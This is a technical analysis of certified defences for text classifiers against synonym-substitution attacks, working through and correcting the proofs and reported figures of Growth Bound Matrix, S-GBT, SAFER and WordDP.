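Bouri and Saoud derive M for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer kind of network that also reads a sequence step by step but updates its memory with linear equations. For CNNs and S4, M follows directly from the weights, but an LSTM requires further interval calculations. The method is fast. An epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation. The method also keeps accuracy close to that of normal training. The CNN labelled 90.2% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly,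 compared with 89.7% for a normally trained one.

The paper's introduction gives 84.3% as the certified robust accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. These numbers match the bidirectional LSTM's results under a single attack, PSO, where the paper's method scored 84.3% and interval bound propagation scored 67.6%. Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it is not a certified accuracy. The same network scored 76.8% under PWWS, which uses a different synonym list.

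To certify a prediction, one would have to multiply M by the distances between synonyms and check that the result is too small to change the label. Bouri and Saoud report no such check. For the LSTM, they compute M only for the last step in each reading direction, so it does not bound the effect of replacing a word in the middle of a review. The method gave good results against the attacks they tried, but it is better understood as a penalty that reduces a network's sensitivity than as a source of certificates.

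Bouri and Saoud compare their method with SAFER, though not with WordDP. Under TextFooler, their network with frozen BERT vectors as input labelled 90.6% of IMDB reviews correctly, against 9.5% for SAFER and 10.3% for BERT without any defence. The SAFER figure is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' certified accuracy of 87% for BERT on the same dataset. TextFooler's synonym list is much looser than SAFER's, so the certificate doesn't cover many of its replacements. But that may not explain why SAFER scored below undefended BERT. Another possibility is that Bouri and Saoud attacked the base classifier without the vote. Either way, the result is weak evidence about SAFER.

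### Bounding the curvature: S-GBT

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method to second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope itself changes. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor T has an entry for every output and every pair of input coordinates, and training penalises the entries of both M and T. They derive it for LSTMs and CNNs. The bound becomes

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

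Bouri and colleagues say that S-GBT gives tighter certified robustness, but for any given network its formula gives a looser bound. The first sum in the formula is the Growth Bound Matrix bound, which is already valid by itself, and the second sum can only increase it. Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the actual slope at the input instead of the largest slope anywhere. Suppose the slope at x is 0.2, the largest slope is 1, the second derivative is at most 0.5, and the input moves by 1. The Growth Bound Matrix then bounds the change in output at 1 and S-GBT bounds it at 1.25, while the actual slope with the same curvature term gives a bound of 0.45. Penalising curvature could still produce a more robust network, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

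The main claim is a certified robust accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics, which would be 23.4 points above the Growth Bound Matrix. This figure, too, is accuracy under the PSO attack. Bouri and colleagues also count only questions that the network labelled correctly before the attack, and it labelled just 63.3% of the unaltered questions correctly. They compare this with Growth Bound Matrix figures identical to those in the 2025 paper, which describes a random sample of test texts and does not mention excluding mislabelled ones.

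To make the PSO results comparable, the table lists each S-GBT figure multiplied by the network's clean accuracy. The comparison assumes that the 2025 figures are shares of all sampled texts.

| Dataset and network | Growth Bound Matrix | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT clean accuracy | S-GBT as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3% | 92.3% | 79.4% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 81.7% |
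| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 67.3% | 90.7% | 63.3% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, bidirectional LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 66.4% | 59.6% |

On this reading, S-GBT does worse than the method it extends in all four cases. The same calculation also reverses its advantage under the other two attacks, PWWS and the genetic attack. Bouri and colleagues do not test SAFER or WordDP, so their results do not show how penalising curvature compares with training on random synonyms and taking a vote.

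## SAFER's certificate: how far two sets of random sentences overlap

SAFER's proof uses only the perturbation sets and the network's vote on the original text. Ye and colleagues calculate exactly how many random versions the original and the attacked text share. The derivation below assumes the vote shares are known exactly. Estimating them from a sample requires a further correction.

### Counting the shared sentences

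A text X has N equally likely random versions, where N is the product of the sizes of its words' perturbation sets. An attacked text X′ also has N random versions, because a word and its synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size.

A sentence is a random version of both texts if, at every position, its word belongs to both perturbation sets. The share of X's random versions that X′ can also produce is therefore the product, over the positions the attacker changed, of

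|P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|,

where x is the original word and x′ its replacement. Unchanged positions contribute a factor of 1.

Suppose only two words in a review have synonyms, and each has a perturbation set of 20 words. The review has 20 × 20 = 400 random versions. The attacker replaces both words. The first replacement's set shares 19 words with the original word's set, and the second's shares 18. The two texts therefore share 19 × 18 = 342 random versions. The other 58 versions of the original, or 14.5%, cannot come from the attacked text, which has 58 versions of its own.

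For any label c, the vote splits into a part from shared versions and a part from unshared ones:

g(X, c) = a + b and g(X′, c) = a + b′.

The part a is the same for both texts, because the same classifier labels the same sentences and each has the same probability, 1/N. The parts b and b′ come from the unshared sentences, so each lies between 0 and u, the fraction that is unshared. The vote for c therefore cannot change by more than u. In the example, no label can gain or lose more than 58 of the 400 votes.

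The argument requires perturbation sets of equal size. Suppose P_x had 10 words and P_x′ had 20, including those 10. The overlap measured from x would be complete, so the formula would imply that the vote cannot change. But half the random versions of the attacked text would contain a word outside P_x, and the classifier might mislabel all of them. A unanimous vote could therefore drop to 50% despite the certificate.

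### The worst attack

The attacker can choose among a huge number of texts, but finding the one with the least overlap takes no search. The positions are independent, and the product falls whenever one of its factors falls. At each word, the worst choice is the synonym whose perturbation set has the least in common with the original's. Ye and colleagues call the resulting fraction

q_x = the minimum of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x| over all synonyms x′ in S_x.

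This is the overlap of x. If the attacker may change only R words, the worst attack changes the R words with the lowest overlaps. The largest possible unshared share is then

q_X = 1 − ∏ q_x, with the product taken over those R words.

The symbols q_x and q_X differ only in the case of the subscript, so they are easy to confuse. A high q_x is good for the defender because it means a word's set changes little under attack, while a high q_X is bad because it means a large part of the vote could change.

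In the example, the overlaps are 0.95 and 0.90, so q_X = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145 if an attacker may change both words. An attacker limited to one word would pick the second, and q_X would be 0.10. Adding the losses at the two words gives 0.15 instead of 0.145 because two of the 400 random versions contain an unshared word at both positions, and the sum counts them twice.

The overlaps depend only on the synonym table and K, so a program can compute them once for the whole vocabulary. Finding q_X for a new review then takes one lookup per word and a multiplication, so nearly all the computation in a certificate goes into the vote.

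In a group of at most K words, all members share one perturbation set, so the overlap is exactly 1. If every word in "The movie was dull" belongs to such a group, the smoothed classifier gives the sentence and every attacked version identical votes, and the attack can't change the majority. For small groups, SAFER therefore has the same effect as merging the synonyms into a single word. In larger groups, such as the giant one that Jia and colleagues found, words can have different perturbation sets, and K sets how many words each set contains.

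### The test on the vote

An attack can do damage twice. A random version that voted for the leading label drops out, and its replacement votes for the runner-up. If y is the leading label and y_B the runner-up, the lead can therefore shrink by up to 2q_X. SAFER issues a certificate if

g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) > 2q_X.

In the example, the lead has to exceed 29 percentage points. With two labels, the leading label therefore needs more than 64.5% of the vote, or at least 259 of the 400 random versions. If 260 are positive and 140 negative, the worst attack changes the split to 202 positive and 198 negative, so the label is still positive.

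With more than two labels, the leading label can need a smaller share of the vote. A product review with a top vote of 55% and a runner-up at 25% has a lead of 30 points, enough for a certificate, because the remaining 20% of the vote is spread over other labels. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule, which requires the leading label to keep more than half the vote in the worst case. This review would fail that rule, since 55% minus 14.5 points is 40.5%. Any text that passes the simpler rule also passes SAFER's, and for two labels the rules are the same.

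An operator often receives a text after the attack and never sees the original. Synonymy in SAFER is symmetric, so if an attacker can turn X into X′ with R swaps, R swaps can also turn X′ back into X. A certificate for the received text therefore also covers the original, and guarantees that the attack has not changed the classifier's answer, though that answer may be wrong for both texts.

### Why the vote alone cannot give more

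Ye and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any leading share p_A and runner-up share p_B, there is a base classifier f\* that produces these shares on X, and for which the worst attack lowers the leading share and raises the runner-up's by exactly q_X each, unless one of them reaches 0 or 1 first.

Such a classifier is easy to build for the 400 versions. Suppose the vote on the original is 250 positive and 150 negative, which is 62.5% and just too low for a certificate. Let f\* assign the labels as follows:

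- positive to all 58 versions that only the original can produce
- positive to 192 of the 342 shared versions, and negative to the other 150
- negative to all 58 versions that only the attacked text can produce

The original gets 250 positive and 150 negative votes, as required. The attacked text gets 192 positive and 208 negative, so its label flips. A defender who knows only that the vote was 250 to 150 cannot rule out f\*, so any method that certified the text from that information alone would sometimes be wrong.

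Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe the same construction as a knapsack problem. In the worst case, the fixed number of votes for the leading label go first to versions that the attacked text cannot produce, because those votes don't count after the attack. Only the remaining votes go to versions that both texts can produce. Chen and colleagues show that, for some kinds of noise, the bound improves if the base classifier must give a definite yes or no instead of a score between 0 and 1. SAFER's bound with exact vote shares stays the same, because its random sentences are all equally likely and the worst case therefore already gives each sentence a definite label.

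The appendix of the SAFER paper has misprints in this proof. In the main case, the printed definition of f\* gives the label y to the intersection of two disjoint sets. That intersection is empty, so the definition guarantees y no votes and allows any label for the versions that should receive y. The definition should use the union, which combines the unshared portion q_X with the remaining p_A − q_X to give p_A, as the theorem requires. The appendix also uses S_X for the set of random sentences, though the main text uses it for the attacker's set. The results hold with these corrections.

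Ye and colleagues prove the bound with a longer argument than the split into a + b above. They minimise over all functions with values between 0 and 1 that have the observed average on X, using a Lagrange multiplier to handle the constraint. This gives the same p_A − q_X. It also gives a formula for perturbation sets of unequal size, which the paper does not develop further.

A similar, earlier theorem applies to numbers instead of words. Lee and colleagues add a random number, drawn uniformly from a fixed range, to each coordinate of an input. The noisy versions of two inputs then fill two boxes, and the guaranteed vote for the second input is the observed vote for the first minus the share of the first box that lies outside the second.

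A tight bound can still be far from what a real network does. Ordinary training would not produce a classifier like f\*, which changes its label exactly where the attacked text's versions stop overlapping with the original's. Lee and colleagues measured the gap for a smoothed network that classifies black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with noise that flips pixels at random. They could certify 92.1% of test images against any one-pixel change and 77.4% against any two-pixel change. When they tried every such change, they found that 95.4% and 92.6% of the images were in fact safe. Their certificate, which is also tight in the sense of the theorem, missed about 3 percentage points for one pixel and 15 for two. SAFER's noise is different, so these figures do not carry over, but they suggest that the gap grows with the number of changes.

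Only further knowledge of the model can close such a gap. Lee and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. If a tree tests each feature at most once, a program can compute the exact worst case by working up from the leaves. On a set of molecules, the exact guaranteed probability differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and by 0.40 for two. Nobody has an equally simple description of a network such as BERT. A certificate that needed one would also lose SAFER's main convenience, that it requires only the labels the network returns.

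Some further knowledge is easy to get, because SAFER already computes the label of every random sentence it draws but uses only the totals in its test. For a given swap, a defender could count how many positive votes came from versions that the attacked text can also produce. In the example, if only 20 of the 250 positive votes came from unshared versions, 230 would survive the attack and the review would be safe. The theorem does not rule this out, since it applies to someone who knows only the two vote shares. But the count would have to cover every permitted combination of swaps, and the simple formula for q_X is possible because it avoids this.

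### How many words a vote can cover

The product of overlaps shrinks with every word the attacker may change. Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 100 points, so a certificate needs q_X < 1/2, or

∏ q_x > 1/2.

A word is exposed if its overlap is below 1. The table gives the largest number of exposed words for which a two-label vote can still certify the prediction, assuming the attacker may change all of them and they all have the same overlap. These numbers are calculated from the formula and are not results from the SAFER paper.

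| Overlap of each exposed word | 80% of the vote | 90% of the vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.98 | 17 | 25 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 35 | 50 | 68 |

If the attack replaces two words in a list of a hundred, the overlap for that list is 0.98. With 35 such words, the original and the attacked review have less than half of their random versions in common, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction.

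With the default setting K = 100, no review with more than 68 exposed words can get a certificate against an attacker who may change all of them, however well the network performs. This is because a word in a group of more than 100 has a perturbation set of exactly 100 words, so its overlap is a whole number of hundredths and, if below 1, is at most 0.99.

Numerical noise behaves the same way. If Lee and colleagues' random numbers lie between −1 and 1, a unanimous vote certifies a change of up to 1 in an input with a single coordinate. With 100 coordinates that may all change, it certifies only about 0.014 in each. This ceiling exists because the noise has a limited range, so a large enough change leaves no overlap. Chen and colleagues point out that noise that can turn any word into any other word in the vocabulary has no such ceiling, because an exactly unanimous vote means that every possible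 sentence has the same label and no attack can succeed. But such noise would usually destroy the meaning of the text, and a unanimous vote would be hard to get.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with longer inputs show a similar limit. They tested a language model that flags harmful requests, using noise that blanks out each token (a word or part of a word) with a fixed probability. If an attacker changes d tokens, the original and altered texts share only the noisy versions in which all d are blank. In SAFER's terms, each changed token therefore has an overlap equal to the blanking probability. With a probability of 0.1, the shared part is one version in 10,000 after four changes and one in 100,000 after five. The detector flags a request if about one version in 22,000 looks harmful, so the certificate can cover at most four changes.

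The researchers lengthened the requests by repeating each one up to five times. On average, the certificates covered 1.8 tokens for the original requests, 3.7 for two copies, and 3.9 for three and five copies. By their own annotation, the number of tokens an attacker could change without removing the harmful meaning rose from 2.1 to 14.6. The longer texts were much harder to disguise, but the certificates stopped improving once they reached the limit of four tokens. SAFER's requirement is stricter, because its leading label must stay ahead of the runner-up after the attack, whereas this detector needs only a tiny share of the vote.

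### Why long reviews can still pass

The ceiling of 68 applies only to exposed words, so a film review, which often runs to hundreds of words, can still fall within it. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1 because the attacker cannot replace them. Words in groups of at most K members also have an overlap of 1. Neither kind is exposed, so a review can contain any number of them.

As a rough guide, 49% of the words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary had no neighbours, 38% belonged to the one giant group, and 13% were spread over smaller groups. In a similar table, most of the exposed words would therefore come from the giant group. These are shares of the vocabulary, not of running text, where a few common words make up much of every review.

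Figures in the same paper suggest that exposure could still be a serious problem. Its table lists at most nine options per word, including the original, and the median review has 10³¹ permitted rewordings, so a typical review must have at least 33 replaceable words. If all of these were exposed with an overlap of 0.98, a certificate would need an almost unanimous vote. SAFER's own results are much better than this would allow, which suggests that its stricter threshold leaves fewer words exposed.

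### Choosing K

Ye and colleagues tested five values of K on IMDB with a CNN, against an attacker who may change every word. The table gives the clean and certified accuracy they reported for each K. The last two columns, calculated from these figures and the bound, give the share of correctly classified reviews that are certified and the largest number of exposed words that a certificate can cover at that K.

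| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct answers | Ceiling on exposed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 74% | 13 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 87% | 34 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 92% | 68 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 94% | 172 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 96% | 692 |

A larger K helps the certificate in two ways. More groups fit entirely inside the perturbation sets, so more words have an overlap of exactly 1. In the groups still too large to fit, two neighbouring lists of 250 words usually share a larger fraction of their words than two lists of 20. Both effects lower q_X, so a smaller lead is enough to certify a sentence. The gap between clean and certified accuracy therefore shrinks at every step, from 22.9 points at K = 20 to 2.4 at K = 1,000.

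The same change makes the random sentences worse. With K = 1,000, a word in a very large group stays unchanged in one draw out of a thousand, and most of its replacements are only distantly related to it. The classifier has to judge the review from the words that have few or no synonyms. Clean accuracy stays high until K = 100, probably because the extra replacements are still fairly close in meaning and the training sentences contain the same noise. It then falls to 67.5% at K = 1,000, in a task where guessing would be right about half the time. Almost every correct answer now has a certificate, but there are far fewer correct answers, and certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

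Certified accuracy peaks between these extremes. From K = 20 to K = 100, the classifier loses less than half a point of clean accuracy and certifies 15.6 points more. From K = 100 to K = 250, it loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy, which outweighs the increase in the certified share.

With lists of 20 words (K = 20), an exposed word has an overlap of at most 0.95, so a certificate can cover at most 13 exposed words. Since 65.58% of the reviews had certificates at this setting, at least that proportion contained 13 or fewer exposed words. Most IMDB reviews are therefore well suited to the method, given SAFER's synonym table. A looser table would connect more words into large groups, and many reviews would then exceed the limit of 13 exposed words.

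The best value of K is less clear from the experiment. Ye and colleagues say they tested on 1,250 randomly selected IMDB reviews, which gives each certified accuracy near the peak a standard error of about one percentage point. K = 100 beats K = 250 by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Most of the reported percentages don't match a whole number of reviews out of 1,250, so they may be averages over several runs or come from a different sample. Ye and colleagues do not say whether they chose K = 100 on separate data. If they chose it on these reviews, the 81.16% is slightly optimistic. The drop at K = 20 and the collapse at K = 1,000 are far too large for these problems to explain.

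## WordDP's certificate: a bound borrowed from differential privacy

WordDP limits the factor by which an attack can raise or lower a label's average score, whereas SAFER limits how many votes an attack can move from one label to another. Wang and colleagues take that factor from differential privacy, treating the sentence as a database of words, and use it to keep the prediction for one text stable.

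### How a privacy bound becomes a certificate

WordDP's base classifier gives each sentence Z a score f_c(Z) for every label c. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A randomised procedure chooses Z based on the input X, and F_c(X) is the expected value of f_c(Z).

Suppose the procedure is ε-differentially private, where any two sentences in the candidate set count as neighbours. Every label then satisfies

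F_c(X) ≤ e^ε · F_c(X′).

Lecuyer and colleagues proved this for images. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that plots the probability that the quantity exceeds t against each threshold t. Under differential privacy, none of these probabilities can grow by more than a factor of e^ε, so the area, and therefore the average, can't either.

An attack can therefore divide the leading label's expected score by at most e^ε and multiply a rival's by at most e^ε. The leading label c stays ahead if

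F_c(X) > e^(2ε) · F_i(X) for every other label i.

With two labels, the leading one needs an expected score above e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)). A lower score can be enough with four labels, because the other three split the remainder. The last column of the table gives the lowest score that can pass, which occurs when those three have equal scores.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Score needed with two labels | Lowest passing score with four labels |
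|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 73.1% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 95.3% | 87.0% |

The thresholds fit Wang and colleagues' results on IMDB, where the share of certified reviews approached zero at an ε of about 1.5. At that ε, a review needs an average score above 95.3% over its random versions, before any allowance for sampling error. In the paper's appendix, about 55% of IMDB reviews were certified at ε = 1 with up to nine swaps. Another column lists 45% to 51% for three swaps, but ε is 1.2 in its heading and 0.4 in the text beside it.

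WordDP's certificate depends on the network's scores, whereas SAFER's depends only on which label scores highest. If a network gives every random version of a review a positive score of 0.6 and a negative score of 0.4, SAFER's vote is unanimous. WordDP uses the ratio of the two scores, which is 1.5, and can certify the review only for ε below about 0.2.

### Choosing sentences by their scores

The condition is useful only with a procedure that really is ε-differentially private. WordDP has to choose among whole sentences, so Wang and colleagues use the exponential mechanism, a standard method for choosing from a list. In the form given in *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023), a utility function q(D, O) measures how well an output O suits a database D. The sensitivity Δq is the largest amount by which any output's utility can differ between neighbouring databases. The mechanism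 chooses O with probability proportional to

exp( ε · q(D, O) / (2Δq) ).

Moving to a neighbouring database changes each output's weight by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by at most the same factor. An output's probability is its weight divided by this sum, so it changes by at most a factor of e^ε. The argument requires both databases to have the same list of possible outputs.

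In WordDP, the outputs are the sentences in the candidate set. The utility of a candidate Z for the input X is

u(X, Z) = exp( −‖f(Z) − f(X)‖₁ ),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences between the two sets of scores, ignoring their signs. A candidate has utility 1 if the network scores it exactly like the input, and less the more the scores differ. Wang and colleagues set the sensitivity to 1 − e⁻¹, about 0.63.

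This example uses the sentence "It was dull" and assumes that "dull", "boring" and "tedious" are synonyms of one another and that the other words have none. The scores in the table are invented to represent a network that handles "tedious" badly.

| Candidate | Negative score | Distance from the input's scores | Utility | Probability at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was dull | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 45% |
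| It was boring | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 31% |
| It was tedious | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 24% |

The expected negative score is 0.62, compared with a plain average of 0.53. The weighting favours candidates whose network scores are close to the input's, which pulls the result towards the network's score for the input. Wang and colleagues intend this, because it limits the accuracy lost to random rewording. A larger ε strengthens this preference but makes the certificate harder to get.

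But the preference is mild at the values of ε that still yield certificates. The most favoured candidate is at most twice as likely as the least favoured at ε = 1, and at most 2.8 times as likely at ε = 1.5.

### Uniform draws with unequal weights

To draw from this distribution exactly, a program would have to run the network on every candidate, because each probability depends on that candidate's scores and on the sum of all the weights. The average IMDB review in Wang and colleagues' data has 270 words. If each word had only two alternatives, a review of that length would have about 26 million candidates for L = 3, and scoring them at 1,000 per second would take over seven hours. Wang and colleagues multiply the number of candidates by the number of draws. One pass would be enough, since the program could store the scores, but even that would be far too slow. *Differential Privacy for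 Sets in Euclidean Space* (2017) describes scoring every possible output as a known obstacle and avoids the exponential mechanism for that reason.

WordDP replaces exact sampling with a simulation:

1. Run the base classifier on the input X.
2. Draw n sentences uniformly from the candidate set and run the base classifier on each.
3. Give each drawn sentence Z the weight w_X(Z) = exp( ε · u(X, Z) / (2Δu) ).
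4. For every label, average the weighted scores w_X(Z) · f_c(Z).

This takes n + 1 runs of the network. The weights correct for drawing candidates uniformly, so a candidate that the exact mechanism would choose twice as often counts twice as much. The simulation never computes the sum of all the weights, which Wang and colleagues call ρ. Dividing by ρ would scale every label's score equally, leaving the order of the labels and the ratios between their scores unchanged.

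The simulation is not differentially private, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In PixelDP, the system of Lecuyer and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if no later part of the network uses the original image after the noise is added. WordDP uses the original sentence again to compute the weights. Wang and colleagues argue that the simulation still gives the exact mechanism's expected scores, multiplied by a constant. The certificate's validity therefore depends on the exact mechanism.

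### Candidate sets that do not match

The checks that follow are independent calculations, not taken from the literature. No published critique or correction of WordDP's proof seems to exist. In their survey, Goyal and colleagues repeat the claim that WordDP provides a certificate, but they do not examine it. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) criticise certified defences for assuming that the defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms, but this objection concerns the setting, not the proof.

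The exponential mechanism needs the same list of outputs for both neighbours, but WordDP builds its list from the input by taking every sentence within L swaps. For example, suppose L = 1 and the synonym pairs are "dull" and "boring", and "film" and "movie". An attacker changes "dull film" to "boring film".

| Sentence | Candidate for "dull film" | Candidate for "boring film" |
|---|---|---|
| dull film | yes | yes |
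| boring film | yes | yes |
| dull movie | yes | no |
| boring movie | no | yes |

WordDP can choose "boring movie" for the attacked text, but never for the original. Differential privacy would require the probability of choosing it for the attacked text to be at most e^ε times the probability for the original, which is zero. No ε satisfies this, so the mechanism is not ε-differentially private between these two texts.

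This problem also arises in privacy research. *A Unifying Privacy Analysis Framework for Unknown Domain Algorithms in Differential Privacy* (Rogers, 2023) describes a program that publishes the most popular words typed in an e-mail client and considers only words that occur in the data. If one user typed a string containing a name and a social security number, publishing that string would reveal the user's presence in the data, however much noise the program added to its count. A privacy proof therefore has to allow a failure probability δ large enough to cover such outcomes.

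The mismatch can produce a false certificate. Suppose the network gives "dull film", "boring film" and "dull movie" a negative score of 0.6, and "boring movie" a negative score of 0. The expected negative score for the original is 0.6. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.55, so WordDP certifies the label "negative" against any single swap. But "boring film", which is one permitted swap away, has an expected negative score of only 0.41, so its label is "positive". These are exact expectations, so sampling error isn't the cause.

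In longer texts, the candidate sets can overlap much less. For a 20-word sentence with five options per word and L = 3, a single swap leaves 18.5% of the 76,081 candidates in both sets, and three swaps leave 2.3%. A candidate typically has three changed words, and the attacked text has different ones, so the candidate usually differs from the attacked text in more than three places and falls outside its set.

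Adding a δ to the proof doesn't rescue the certificate here. The general condition of Lecuyer and colleagues is

F_c(X) > e^(2ε) · F_i(X) + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

and no text can satisfy it once δ reaches one half, because the term with δ is then at least 1. In the 20-word example, δ has to cover the probability of choosing a candidate that the attacked text cannot produce. At ε = 1 this is at least 69% after one swap and 95% after three, even if the weights favour the shared candidates as strongly as they can.

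### A set fixed around the clean text

The mismatch disappears on a more charitable reading, in which WordDP builds the candidate set once, around the clean text X, and uses it for both X and every attacked version X′. Both texts then have the same list of outputs, and "boring movie" is never a candidate in the two-word example. The paper can be read this way because Wang and colleagues define their privacy property for pairs of sentences that both belong to the candidate set of some input X, and they write the utility function as if the set were given in advance.

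A deployed classifier receives only X′, not X. If it receives "boring film", the original could have been "dull film", "boring movie" or "boring film" itself, and each has a different candidate set. The defender can build a set only around the received text. That changes the smoothed classifier, so a certificate computed earlier for the clean text doesn't apply to its prediction for the received text. A defender who had the clean text could classify that instead.

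Certifying the received text X′ does not help either. If the candidate set is fixed around X′, the certificate guarantees only that a classifier using that set would give the clean text X the same label. The deployed system would have used the candidate set of X on the clean text, and might have given it a different label. SAFER avoids this problem because its perturbation sets depend only on the word in each position. The defender can therefore run the same procedure on any text, and the proof accounts for how much the random versions of two texts differ.

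Image researchers have met a similar difficulty with noise whose strength depends on the input. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) acknowledges that the usual certificate doesn't apply directly to such noise, and adds a memory to the classifier to address this. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that most earlier methods of this type had no valid guarantee. They also showed that on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, if a label has 99.9% of the vote at one image, no certificate can cover a second image whose noise is more than about 5% narrower. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about methods whose noise changes with the attack, and states that the clean and the attacked input must go through the same smoothed classifier.

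Without a proof, WordDP with a small L is an empirical defence, and its certified accuracy is not a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. Its certificates may still be correct for most texts, because averaging over reworded sentences probably makes many predictions stable, and an attack can succeed only if the network errs on particular candidates, as in the two-word example.

### When every word may change

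The candidate sets do match if L is at least the number of replaceable words and every word in a synonym set has that same set as its own. Substitutions can then turn any candidate sentence into any other, so the original and the attacked text have the same candidate set. In the two-word example with L = 2, each of the four sentences is a candidate for each of the others.

In this case, however, differential privacy is unnecessary. A defender could draw uniformly from the shared list and take an unweighted average of the scores. The average is the same for the original and every attacked version, so no attack can change the label. The defender needs no ε, and the top label needs no minimum lead beyond an allowance for sampling error. SAFER has the same effect on small groups of synonyms.

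WordDP's weights make the result depend on the input again. If an attacker changes "It was dull" to "It was tedious", the plain average of the negative scores stays at 0.53, but the weighted average at ε = 1 falls from 0.62 to 0.44, and the label changes. This doesn't contradict the bound, because 0.62 is well below the threshold of 0.881 and WordDP would not have certified the sentence. But it shows that an attacker can change the weighted average in a way that wasn't possible with the plain average, and the e^(2ε) condition is meant to limit the damage.

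This also explains how ε affects the number of certificates. As ε approaches zero, the weights become equal and the lead required for a certificate approaches zero. A larger ε makes the result depend more on the input and raises the required lead. It also brings the result closer to the network's own answer for the text it receives, which helps on clean text but may hurt on attacked text, where that answer is more likely to be wrong.

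### A distance that can reach 2

Two further errors in the proof are harmless, provided the candidate sets match. Wang and colleagues derive the sensitivity of 1 − e⁻¹ from the claim that the distance between two sets of scores lies between 0 and 1, but it can be as large as 2. If the scores change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), each differs by 1 and the differences add up to 2. In the "dull" example, the distance to "tedious" is 1.6. The utility can therefore fall to e⁻², about 0.14, and the correct sensitivity is 1 − e⁻², about 0.86. Because its formula uses the smaller sensitivity, the mechanism can guarantee privacy only at about 1.37ε.

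In the proof for the simulated version, Wang and colleagues also use the same normaliser ρ for both texts. They use it to convert the simulated scores of X₁ into exact ones, apply the privacy bound, and then use it again to convert back for X₂. But ρ is the sum of weights that depend on the input's own scores, so it can differ between texts. At ε = 1, it is 4.92 for "It was dull" and 4.72 for "It was tedious".

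A direct argument avoids both errors:

1. Compare the weight of one candidate under the two texts. Its utility differs by at most 0.86, so its weight differs by at most a factor of exp(ε · 0.86 / (2 · 0.63)), or about e^(0.68ε).
2. A label's weighted average over the shared list therefore changes by at most the same factor.
3. The smoothed classifier compares the labels' averages for one text at a time, so ρ plays no part in the comparison.
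4. The leading label stays ahead if its average is more than e^(1.37ε) times the runner-up's.

WordDP requires a factor of e^(2ε), which is stricter than necessary. On a shared candidate set, its certificates are valid despite the two errors, and a corrected condition would give more certificates. With two labels, the corrected condition would lower the required score from 88.1% to 79.7% at ε = 1, and from 95.3% to 88.6% at ε = 1.5.

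A similar mistake invalidated another text method entirely. *ADePT* (2021), by Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, rewrites sentences so that the output should not reveal the user's original wording. It turns a sentence into a vector, shortens the vector to length C if it is longer, adds random noise and turns the result back into text. The paper claims to prove that the method is differentially private, but Habernal (2021) showed in *When differential privacy meets NLP* that it is not. The noise has to match the largest possible sum of absolute coordinate differences between two vectors. Krishna and colleagues instead used 2C, the largest straight-line distance.

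Habernal's counterexample needs only two coordinates. The vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) are both shorter than C, but their coordinate differences add up to 8C/3, more than the maximum of 2C that ADePT's proof uses. In n dimensions the correct maximum is 2C√n, so vectors of typical size, with 32 to 1,024 coordinates, need a noise scale about 6 to 32 times what the proof allows for. In Habernal's simulations with 32 coordinates and vectors spread widely before shortening, almost no pair had the claimed protection. More noise would repair the method, but Habernal expects it to make the rewritten text less useful, so ADePT's reported results no longer support its claims.

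In *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, Habernal also found false privacy claims in several papers that build on DPText. After the ADePT case, Habernal advised researchers who rely on formal guarantees to write out their proofs in full and have them checked closely. That advice also applies to robustness work such as WordDP. Its privacy proof checks only the range of the utility function and relies for the rest on the standard theorem, which assumes a fixed list of outputs.

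### Why the bound does not grow with L

WordDP's condition is the same whether an attacker may change three words or forty. In most applications of differential privacy, a larger change requires a larger ε or more noise. In PixelDP, for example, doubling the size of the attack doubles ε if the noise is fixed, and keeping ε the same requires doubling the noise. If WordDP had a bound of e^ε for each changed word, the bound for L words would be e^(Lε), and the certificate would require a ratio of e^(2Lε). With ε = 0.1 per word, certifying a two-label text would require an expected score of 73.1% against five swaps and 95.3% against fifteen.

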